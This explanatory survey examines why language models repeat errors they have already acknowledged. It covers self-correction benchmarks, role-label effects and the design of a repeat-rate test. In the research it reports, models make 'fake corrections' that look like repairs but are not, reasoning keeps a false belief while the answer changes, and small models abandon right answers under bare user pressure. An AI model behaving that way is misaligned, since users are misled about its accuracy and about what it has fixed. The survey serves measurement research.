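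These results suggest how a model in the bridge example could correctly explain that the register entry undermines 1932 and still use 1932 in its next calculation. As in the earlier experiments on small models that kept outdated conclusions, the model would have the new information in its context but fail to apply it. However, a current model would probably find the bridge example much easier than these logic problems, because the register gives the date directly.

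A model can also answer correctly while its reasoning still contains the mistake. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered a small reasoning model's internal state so that it misreported what the user had asked for. When the user then stated the real request, the model followed it, but its reasoning kept the false version and treated the correction as a change of mind. This happened with all three kinds of request tested, though Ou reports only one example of each.

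If the same thing happened in the bridge conversation, the model could answer 1935 while its reasoning still treated 1932 as the original fact and 1935 as the user's preference. The correction would look successful to the user. But on a service that keeps earlier reasoning in the context, that mistaken reasoning would be part of the model's input when the user asked how old the bridge was in 1950.

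## Why models overlook errors in their own text

When the model in the bridge example answers 18, nobody has objected to that answer yet. To avoid repeating the mistake, the model has to catch it without help while writing.

To correct an error, a model has to find it and fix it, and it may also acknowledge it. The model finds the error here by noticing that the year behind its calculation conflicts with the register entry. It may acknowledge the error by writing, for example, "I used 1932 again, which is wrong", and it fixes the error by answering 15. A model can have one of these abilities without another, since it can also switch to the right date without mentioning the error. Many experiments measure only one of the three, so two results that seem to conflict may both be right.

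### Finding an error and fixing it

In 2023, several research groups reported that models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. The researchers called this *intrinsic self-correction* because the model received no outside information about whether it was right.

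The reviews made the answers worse. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions, so the first drop is eight answers, but accuracy also fell for Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo.

Some earlier studies used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop reviewing, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues applied the same rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models' basic problem was judging whether their own reasoning was correct.

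Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, and marked the first mistaken step in each, if there was one. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped one at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly about where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 52.9% of the time.

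To test whether PaLM 2 could correct mistakes that had already been located, the researchers used a program to cut each solution off just before the mistake. PaLM 2 then rewrote that step, with up to eight attempts to produce something different, and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong final answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%. In the January 2024 post *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, Tyen suggested that the inability to find mistakes was a big reason why models failed to correct their own reasoning.

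This fixing procedure had the advantage of removing the wrong step before the model tried again, whereas the bridge transcript still contains 1932. The experiment also doesn't show that models have special difficulty with their own mistakes, because GPT-4 was looking for errors in PaLM 2's work.

Later studies found both problems in newer models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) cites research in which even the best models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five non-reasoning models reviewed their own answers and made 342 of them worse and 233 better. When a right answer became wrong, the main cause in 69.6% of cases was that the model had criticised something correct.

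### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" before they give a final answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how much these checks achieve. The researchers collected 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight models working on mathematics problems. Another model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, so that the researchers could compare successive answers.

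More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged in substance, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first possible answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make the checks look less useful than they are, because many of the first answers were already right. For example, if a model's first answers were right 80% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points would mean it had fixed at least 17.5% of the wrong ones. The method also doesn't count mistakes that a model caught before it reached its first answer.

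Still, most of the benefit of reasoning seems to come from getting the first answer right. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on reasoning texts that contained either one possible answer or six. The texts with six answers raised accuracy by about four points more than those with one, and nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. Checking after an answer helped even less in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five of its wrong answers this way, all by changing the format, while QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

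*FoE* (2026) tested what reasoning models do when a prompt tells them that their working contains an error. These models often write several solutions to a problem before choosing one. When the error was in the first solution, they corrected it 67.1% of the time. Another 32.4% of the time they made what the paper calls a fake correction, which looks like a correction but doesn't repair the error. When the error was in a later solution, they made a fake correction 64.2% of the time, refused 31.1% of the time, and corrected the error less than 5% of the time.

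### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because something stops it from using that knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, lack of knowledge alone can't explain the failure.

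Tsui, an independent researcher, first published the benchmark in July 2025. It has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

blind spot = 1 − p(right final answer | error in the model's reply) ÷ p(right final answer | same error in the user's message)

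A score of 0 means the model recovers equally often in both versions, and a score of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, correctly answered 99.7% of the trivial questions when the error was in the user's message, but only 42.7% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot on these questions was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%.

Across 14 open models without reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was much smaller when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

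| Where the error was | Trivial questions (%) | School mathematics (%) | Harder mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| In the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Because every question in the benchmark contains an error, the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The results from 2023 suggest that this could happen often.

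Besides who appears to have made the mistake, the two versions differ in whether the model can stop. After "The answer is 3.", the model's own reply looks complete, so it can end there. When the error is in the user's message, the model has to write a reply. This difference may explain part of the gap, and adding "Wait" removes the option of stopping. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role label from that of the error's position in the conversation.

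#### The explanation from training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a basic language model into a chatbot. People who write or select these examples prefer polished answers, so the assistant in them rarely makes a mistake and then corrects it. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in eight sets of training examples. In five sets for ordinary models, the typical example contained none. Of the three sets for reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in another.

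To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Most of the change came from better recovery from the model's own errors. On school mathematics, its accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. But its accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller under Tsui's formula.

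Reasoning models had a blind spot that was close to zero or even negative. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% accuracy after an error in its own reply. Turning reasoning on raised this to 84.3%, and adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised it to 86.8%. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning protected Qwen3 models from self-conditioning in the running-sum task.

Tsui also measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between the two versions of the test. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activity towards the pattern for a user's error raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift in a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that the model's internal representation of the role affects whether it corrects an error. It doesn't explain the whole blind spot, since accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. "Wait"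 barely moved the model's activity in the same direction, so it seemed to work mostly in some other way.

#### Mistakes the models really made

The average of 64.5% applies to errors that an experimenter inserted. Tsui also tested several small models on mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, presenting each one in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. They may not have known the right answer for the rest, in which case moving the mistake to a user's message wouldn't help.

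The bridge example probably falls between these two cases. The weights favour the wrong year, as they would for a natural mistake, but the right year is in the context, so the model could find the error by comparing the two years.

### The same claim under different labels

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, a paper from June 2026, looked more closely at the effect of labels. They inserted a false claim into a model's earlier working, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and then told the model to audit its reasoning. In the baseline test, the claim appeared only in the working. In the other tests, an exact copy also appeared in one of four places:

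- a user's message
- a user's message that began with "Wait"
- the result of a tool
- a block of system text labelled "memory"

The researchers tested nine models on arithmetic and two kinds of logic puzzle, in 12 combinations of model and subject with 30 tasks each. Another model judged whether each reply explicitly identified the false claim as wrong. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the new labels significantly increased how often replies did so, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine still had a significant result after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

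The results for Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic show how much the label can matter, and also why flagging an error is different from fixing it.

| Where the extra copy appeared | Flagged the false claim (%) | Right final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra copy | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| User's message beginning with "Wait" | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| User's message | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool result | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Memory | 86.7 | 56.7 |

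Without an extra copy, Llama never flagged the false claim but still gave the right final answer in 21 of 30 tasks, apparently by redoing the calculation without mentioning the mistake. With the memory label, it flagged the claim in 26 tasks but gave the right answer in only 17. With the tool label, it flagged the claim once and gave the right answer in 26 tasks. None of the differences in final answers was statistically significant, so the memory label may not have made the answers worse. But the large increase in flagging did not bring a matching increase in right answers.

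Chen and colleagues explain their results by what they call *addressability*. They argue that a model can check a claim in its own working but hasn't learned to single it out and reject it. In their account, training gives a model far more practice at responding to messages from others. General warnings didn't help much. When told that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, Qwen2.5-72B flagged the false claim in only 3.3% of tasks, compared with 70.0% when a copy of the claim appeared under the memory label.

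Other tests on the same model support part of this explanation. Repeating the claim inside the model's own working raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%, so the second copy wasn't enough by itself. The role doesn't seem to be the main factor either, because the rate was 30.0% when the copy appeared in system text under a meaningless label, "xqzy", slightly below the 33.3% for a copy in plain brackets with no new role. The word "memory" therefore accounted for much of the gain. The poor results for the tool label are hard to interpret because models receive tool results in different formats, and one of the nine models had no such format.

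The study can't show how common unflagged errors are, because the researchers used only tasks in which the model, when not told to audit its work, had failed to flag the false claim. Some reasoning models also had little room to improve. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim every time, whatever the label.

### Errors the model has already admitted

Neither experiment tested an error that the model had already acknowledged. The mistakes in both were new, and nobody had corrected them.

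The blind spot matters most once the model has started to repeat the mistake. Suppose it begins its answer about 1950 with "The bridge opened in 1932, so". The wrong date is now in its own unfinished reply, much as in Tsui's test. A model without reasoning would probably go on to subtract 1932, even if it would have corrected a user who wrote the same words. A reasoning model would be more likely to stop and check. If the model writes only "18", the error is harder to catch because the date it used doesn't appear in the reply.

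Tsui's results don't explain why the model would return to 1932. Role labels might even make that less likely. Chen and colleagues cite research in which most chat models followed a user's statement over a conflicting one from the assistant. In the bridge transcript, this tendency should favour the correction, which came from the user. For the model to repeat 1932, its stored knowledge, or competition between the two dates in the context, would have to outweigh this tendency.

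The arithmetic tests also differ from the bridge example because the model can check the answer without a source. It can recalculate 5 × 16 and reject 96 wherever it appears. It can only check the bridge's opening year, 1932, against the register entry, so a label that encourages checking would do little good if that entry were missing.

A memory label could do harm if the model is told to trust its memory. In another test, Chen and colleagues inserted false claims into arithmetic tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had previously solved. The model used the false claim in its final answer 83.3% of the time when the claim appeared in its own working, but only 3.3% of the time when it appeared under the memory label. Telling the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate under the memory label to 70.0%. If a product saved "the bridge opened in 1932" as a note and told the model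 to trust its notes, the model might not look for the register entry.

None of these percentages measures how often a model repeats an error it has acknowledged. An acknowledgement might help the model catch the same error later, because the context then contains a clear rejection of 1932, or it might make no difference once the model has written the date again. An experimenter could test this by starting the model's answer about 1950 with "The bridge opened in 1932, so" in two versions of the conversation, both with the register entry but only one with the acknowledgement. The experimenter should record separately whether the model flags the old date and whether it answers 15. The experiment could also have the model review the answer in a separate session, where it would read the answer as someone else's text.

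## How to test whether a correction lasts

Most of the experiments described so far leave out part of the bridge example. Some stop as soon as the model revises its answer, and others use errors that nobody corrects. To measure how often an admitted error returns, a tester has to take a model through the error, the correction and the admission, then keep asking questions that could bring the error back.

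### Building the conversation

The test has five steps:

1. Ask a question that the model gets wrong without any prompting towards the wrong answer.
2. Show the model evidence that contains the right answer.
3. Check that the model's reply admits the earlier answer was wrong.
4. Continue with several exchanges on other subjects.
5. Ask a probe, which can repeat the question, paraphrase it, ask for something that follows from the answer, or set a task that uses it.

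A wrong answer in step 1 may be a fluke. If a model answers 1932 half the time and 1935 the other half, it may later give the right date by chance, and the correction will seem to have lasted. The tester should therefore ask the question in several new chats, with different wordings, and keep only errors that usually return. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) applied a strict version of this rule to models' preferences, keeping a question only if the model chose the same option in all seven paraphrases.

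Conversations that fail step 3 don't count towards the repeat rate, but the tester should report how many there were. A model that admits only errors it can easily correct will have a low repeat rate even if it handles evidence badly in general.

The unrelated exchanges in step 4 can themselves affect the result. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adding two user messages that only clarified a requirement lowered average accuracy across eight models by 4.4 percentage points. A tester comparing two versions of the conversation should therefore include the same unrelated exchanges in both.

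For step 5, the old and new dates must lead to different answers. Asking which decade the bridge opened in would be useless, because both dates fall in the 1930s. It also helps to write down in advance what each date implies, such as the bridge being 18 or 15 years old in 1950. Each probe should run in its own copy of the conversation, because if the model answers "1935" to a direct question, that answer joins the context and makes the next probe easier.

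### Pressure and evidence

A user who objects to an answer may express disagreement, suggest another answer or provide evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate *pressure* messages, which disagree without adding information, from *evidence* messages, which supply something relevant. They measure the response to each with its own rate:

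unsupported yielding = P(wrong after pressure | right at first)

rational updating = P(right after evidence | wrong at first)

A good model would score low on yielding and high on updating. The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average updating rate, 64.1%, but also the highest yielding rate, 73.6%. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rates, 53.7% for updating and 17.1% for yielding. A test that measured only updating would have ranked Llama-3.2-3B first, although it gave up most of its right answers under pressure.

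When the user introduced the same text with "I think" instead of presenting it as a reference note, average updating fell by 7 to 15 points, depending on the model. A tester should therefore keep the wording fixed, since "the county register gives 1935" and "I think it was 1935" may produce different results.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. After such training, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B yielded to pressure on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it updated its answers on evidence given as a reference note fell by 53.7 points. Measuring low sycophancy is therefore a poor substitute for testing corrections directly.

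The pressure message in these experiments also named a wrong answer, so it combined disagreement with a suggestion. Tran tested disagreement alone. When a user wrote only that the answer seemed wrong, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. In the bridge test, a tester could compare three messages: a bare objection, the date 1935 without a source, and the register entry. Ma and colleagues stopped after the model's second reply, so their rates measure whether the model accepts a correction but not whether the correction lasts.

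### The repeat rate

The main result of the test is

repeat rate = P(same wrong answer on the probe | wrong at first, evidence given, error admitted)

Only conversations that meet the conditions after the bar count. An age of 18 counts as a repeat of the 1932 error. The tester should record an age of 25 separately, as a new error.

Models can often replace one wrong answer with another. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that when a user questioned Claude's wrong replies to answerable questions, Claude kept its wrong answer in 56.9% to 58.8% of cases, corrected it in 11.8% to 23.5%, and gave a different wrong answer in 19.6% to 29.4%, depending on how the user questioned it. Counting only the old answers would understate Claude's errors, while counting every wrong answer as a repeat would overstate how often it returned to the old one.

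The timing of the test also matters, because checking only the final answer misses errors that returned and were corrected again. In *BiVerify* (2026), a model repeatedly checked and revised its own solutions to mathematics problems. Of the 288 wrong solutions it corrected at some point, 261 (90.6%) were right at the end, but only 248 (86.1%) had stayed right since they were first corrected. The other 13 had become wrong again before the model corrected them again. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) counts a repair as lasting only if the answer is right at every later checkpoint. About 83% of Qwen3's repairs and 82% of DeepSeek's lasted for the next four checkpoints.

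*SecondChance* (2026), a test of AI agents, counts a correction as a *regression* if a later recorded state undoes it. It found regressions in 13 of 84 corrected runs on one set of tasks, 4 of 58 on another and 1 of 26 on a third. These counts would miss changes between two recorded states. Similarly, if a user asks about the bridge only after 20 exchanges, the answer doesn't show what the model would have said after ten. Asking at different points in separate copies of the conversation would show when the old date tends to return.

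None of these figures measures how often models repeat errors they have acknowledged, because the models were revising solutions or carrying out tasks and no one required them to admit an error first.

### Controls

The repeat rate alone doesn't show why the model went back to its old answer, so the tester also needs versions of the conversation that each remove one possible cause.

| Version | What it isolates |
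|---|---|
| The same conversation with the wrong answer removed | The pull of the old answer in the transcript |
| A new chat with the evidence | The model's ability to apply the evidence |
| A new chat without the evidence | The error stored in the weights |
| A false correction of a right answer | The model's willingness to accept any correction |

Removing the wrong answer takes care because the acknowledgement often repeats it. One solution is to replace the model's first answer with "I don't know" and the acknowledgement with "Thank you, the bridge opened in 1935," while keeping the register entry and the unrelated exchanges the same. If the model answers 15 more often, the difference comes from the old answer and the admission that followed it. Replacing them with random text would be a worse control, for the reasons given in the discussion of the Wikipedia filler.

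The new chat with the evidence contains only the register entry and the probe. If the model still gets the bridge's age wrong there, it may have trouble with the subtraction or may not rely on the register. If the model usually answers as if the bridge opened in 1935 even without the register entry, the original error was not stable enough to include.

For the false correction, the tester chooses a question that the model answers correctly and has the user insist on a wrong answer. The tester should run this both with and without the real evidence in the context. In Kwon's experiments with shortened notes, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus rejected a confidently stated wrong value in every trial when the notes contained the original figures. Without those figures, the models mostly declined to answer, but Sonnet accepted the wrong value in 9% of trials and Opus in 3%.

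*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* shows that a result can be misleading without matched controls. In one of its 414 tasks, a user plans to buy four bags, suggests two instead, and then decides to stay with four. The total should still be $300, but a model that uses the rejected number will answer $150.

The eight models averaged 91.7% when they received the whole task in one message, but 47.4% when the information arrived over several messages that included a rejected change. Most of the drop came from spreading the task over several messages, which lowered the average by 36.3 points by itself. Adding neutral clarifications lowered it by another 4.4 points, and the rejected change accounted for only 3.6. The researchers also checked whether the new wrong answers contained the rejected information, as a tester would look for 18 in the bridge example.

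### A worked example

Suppose a tester has collected 110 errors that a model makes reliably and admits after seeing the evidence. After ten unrelated exchanges, the tester asks one question about each corrected fact from another angle. The model gets 33 of these questions wrong. In 24 cases it gives the old answer or something that follows from it, and in nine it gives a new wrong answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
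|---|---|---|
| Repeat rate | 24 ÷ 110 | 21.8% |
| New errors | 9 ÷ 110 | 8.2% |
| All errors | 33 ÷ 110 | 30.0% |
| All errors in a new chat with the evidence | 14 ÷ 110 | 12.7% |

The difference between the last two rows is 17.3 percentage points. That part of the overall error rate is tied to the conversation, because the model had the same evidence and questions in the new chats. The old answer may not be responsible for all of it, since the conversation was also longer and contained unrelated exchanges. To find out how much the old answer contributed, the tester would have to run the version without the wrong answer.

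#### Sampling error

With 110 errors, chance has a noticeable effect on the result. The standard error of the repeat rate is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.218 × 0.782 ÷ 110) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so the data fit a true repeat rate anywhere from about 14% to 30%. A test of this size couldn't reliably distinguish a model that repeats 18% of its admitted errors from one that repeats 25%.

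Comparing each probe with the same probe in a new chat usually gives a more precise result than comparing two separate groups. Suppose the model gets 11 probes wrong in both versions, 22 only in the original conversation and 3 only in the new chat. The 11 shared errors cancel out, and the difference is (22 − 3) ÷ 110, or 17.3 points. Its standard error depends on the 25 probes where the two results differ:

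√(22 + 3 − (22 − 3)² ÷ 110) ÷ 110 ≈ 0.042

The interval is about 9 to 26 percentage points. If the tester had used a different set of 110 errors for the new chats, the same percentages would have given a wider interval, about 7 to 28 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

Even a large difference can be inconclusive. *SecondChance* compared agents that restarted a task with agents that continued after someone had corrected their mistake. The agents that restarted succeeded 10.6 percentage points less often, but the confidence interval ran from 25.3 points less to 2.0 points more, so the experiment didn't establish which approach was better.

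#### Repeated samples

Chat products usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same probe can produce different answers. One model might always repeat the same 24 of 110 errors and never repeat the rest, while another might have a 21.8% chance of repeating each one. Both would average a repeat rate of 21.8%, so running each probe once couldn't distinguish them. Running each probe ten times would, because the first model would repeat its errors on the same 24 probes every time.

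Treating those 1,100 answers as independent would wrongly reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points. For the model that always repeats the same 24 errors, the extra answers add no information about how it would handle other questions, so the standard error should stay at 3.9 points.

The calculation should therefore treat each original error and all the answers that belong to it as one unit. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* does this when it estimates uncertainty by *bootstrap resampling*, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the data and measures how much the result changes. Each draw keeps repairs from the same problem together.

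### Natural and planted errors

A strong model may make so few errors that finding 110 suitable ones takes thousands of questions. Different models also make different errors, so their repeat rates may come from questions of unequal difficulty. Writing a wrong answer into the transcript under the label "assistant" is much easier, and it lets the tester use the same questions for every model and compare versions of the conversation with and without the error.

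If the model would have answered correctly by itself, its weights probably favour the right answer. An error planted in its earlier reply then tests only how much the transcript raises the chance of a wrong answer, so the measured repeat rate may be lower than it would be for the model's own errors. The model may also notice the change. Wang and colleagues found that leading models sometimes recognise that they didn't write an earlier reply, or return to their own answer without mentioning the change.

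Planted errors can be misleading even when they look realistic. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted mistakes into worked solutions and trained three small models to notice and fix them. A Qwen2.5 model then recognised 94% of planted mistakes in small Sudoku puzzles, but only 8% of mistakes that a model had made naturally. On multiplication, a Gemma 3 model recognised 83% of planted mistakes and 20% of natural ones.

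The planted multiplication mistakes were close copies of real ones. When the researchers generated 10,000 planted versions of each faulty step, at least 95% of the natural mistakes appeared among them word for word. The models had practised only on planted mistakes, so the difference may be smaller in an ordinary chatbot. Still, a model's success with planted mistakes is weak evidence of how well it will handle its own. The models also often acknowledged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step, which is very close to the bridge failure within a single solution.

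Natural errors are better for estimating a repeat rate because they include whatever caused the model's original wrong answer. Planted errors are more useful for comparing versions of a transcript. Ideally, a tester would use both, as Tsui did when measuring how well models correct themselves.

### Scoring the replies

A program can check whether the model answered 15 or 18. Acknowledgements and answers inside longer tasks are harder to score, so researchers often use another model to judge them.

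*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) has a scoring guide for corrections. The benchmark tests voice assistants that can listen and speak at the same time. In one example, an automated examiner orders a cold coffee and then asks for a hot one. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the transcript and gives the assistant one of five grades:

- **5:** it detects and acknowledges the correction, and fully updates the information.
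- **4:** it detects and acknowledges the correction, but doesn't clearly mention or update the information afterwards.
- **3:** it detects and acknowledges the correction, but doesn't respect it afterwards.
- **2:** it detects the correction, but doesn't clearly acknowledge it.
- **1:** it neither detects nor responds to the correction.

Grade 3 comes closest to a repeated error, although the examiner in the coffee example is changing its own order, not correcting the assistant's mistake. The scale gives acknowledgement too much weight to measure how often errors repeat. An assistant that silently changed the order to hot coffee could get a 2, while one that acknowledged the change and then confirmed a cold coffee would get a 3. An average also doesn't show how often grade 3 occurs. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime averaged 4.02 with a fast-paced examiner, which could mean nearly all 4s or a mixture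 of 5s and 3s. Recording acknowledgement and later use of the correction as two separate yes-or-no results would be clearer.

The correlation between the judge's grades and human grades was also weaker for corrections (0.59, where 1 would be perfect) than for the benchmark's other four measures.

Simple word matching can count a repeated error as a correction. A program that looks for the right answer, "1935", would accept "the bridge opened in 1932, not 1935". Tran's program made this mistake with Mistral-7B, which often mentioned the right answer but rejected it. When a retrieved note supplied the right answer, the program counted 71% of 139 persistent errors as repaired. The figure fell to 25% after a language model read the full replies. Tran also tried using a model to judge every answer, but it fell short of the accuracy standard he had set in advance.

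Mistakes in scoring the first answer matter too. Before running one experiment, Tran set 15% as the threshold for concluding that a message without the right answer could repair persistent errors. Scored by word matching, one such message repaired 15 of Llama-3-8B's 160 errors, or 9.4%. Labels that relied on language models raised the count to 24, exactly 15%, but by those same labels, nine of the 24 answers had been right from the beginning and needed no repair. In a repeat-rate test, a right first answer that the judge mistook for an error could similarly count as a lasting correction.

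The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on how common repeated errors are. If p is the true repeat rate, m is the share of repeats the judge misses, and f is the share of other answers it wrongly counts as repeats, then

measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the judge misses 10% of repeats and wrongly flags 5% of other answers. A true repeat rate of 21.8% would be measured as 23.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 1% would be measured as 5.9%, and most of the apparent repeats would be the judge's mistakes.

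When a model judges the answers, people should read every answer it counts as a repeat, along with a random sample of the rest. In Tran's study, two people independently labelled 300 replies and agreed on 253 of the 272 clear cases. Neither the human readers nor the model judge should know which version of the conversation an answer came from. When deciding whether the error was repeated, they should see the probe and the answer but not the earlier apology, which might make them more lenient.

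## What multi-turn evaluations have found

Researchers have run several large evaluations of multi-turn conversation, but for other purposes, so each covers only part of what is needed to measure how often models repeat errors they have acknowledged. Only *SecondChance* checks whether later steps undo a correction, and it tracks what AI agents do to files, accounts and orders, not what they say about a fact.

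### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into parts, which they call *shards*. One instruction was a school mathematics problem about a boy called Jay, and its parts were roughly these:

1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
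3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth message, the obvious answer is 3 hours. The fifth message changes the answer to 5 hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour. A model that has already answered 3 must now change its answer, even though nobody has told it that 3 was wrong.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one part per message. Each conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Laban and colleagues read several hundred of these conversations and found that the simulation software had made mistakes in fewer than 5% of them.

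"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, math problems, descriptions of tables and summaries of documents. Each model tried each instruction ten times in each of three formats: the original wording, the instruction split into parts and listed in one message, and the same parts spread over several messages.

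Splitting instructions into pieces and spreading them over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with the original wording. Giving the pieces in a single list kept 95.1% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 97.3% of the database queries right from the original instructions, 94.9% from the list, and 43.8% when the information was spread over several messages.

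The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which a model can later confuse with the user's requirements.

#### Aptitude and unreliability

Each run received a score from 0 to 100. For the ten scores that a model earned on one instruction in one format, Laban and colleagues defined two measures:

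aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Spreading an instruction over several messages lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Laban and colleagues concluded that the models mostly kept their ability but became much less consistent.

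The definitions exaggerate that contrast. Four of the six tasks have only two possible scores, 0 for a wrong answer and 100 for a right one. With ten runs, two right answers are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100. A model could therefore go from ten right answers to two with no drop in aptitude, while its unreliability rose from 0 to 100. The result does show that models could often still solve a task in some of their attempts, but a user usually makes only one attempt.

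Reducing the randomness in token selection made little difference when instructions arrived in pieces. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. With instructions in pieces, it stayed at around 30 points, even when both GPT-4o and the simulated user were at the lowest setting. Replies still vary slightly at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply presumably affects every reply after it.

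Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight parts to test how the number of parts affected the reliability of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable when an instruction was split into just two parts, and splitting it further made little difference.

#### How this relates to a repeated error

Laban and colleagues give four likely causes of the drop: models answer too early, rely too heavily on their own earlier wrong attempts, neglect the middle of the conversation and write too much. The second cause would also apply to the bridge conversation, where the answer of 1932 is still in the transcript. But it can't explain the whole drop, because Huang and colleagues recovered only part of the lost accuracy when they removed the earlier replies from similar mathematics problems.

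Answering too early seems to lower accuracy considerably. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to hold back its answer while information was missing, then to answer as it would have if it had received everything at once. Its accuracy on instructions given in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, the user only added information and never pointed out a mistake, so the model had no reason to admit one. The simulation also stopped at the first correct answer, so it couldn't have detected a model later returning to an earlier wrong answer. The 39% drop in performance shows that models handle gradually revealed information badly, which makes a first mistake more likely, but it doesn't measure how often a mistake returns after a correction.

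#### Newer models

Laban and his team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Models improved most in Python, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

The improvement may be smaller than those two figures suggest. The 39% is the loss relative to the instructions' original wording, whereas The Decoder describes the new figure as a loss relative to the single list. Relative to the list, the loss in the original study was about 36%, so the newer models may have gained only three percentage points.

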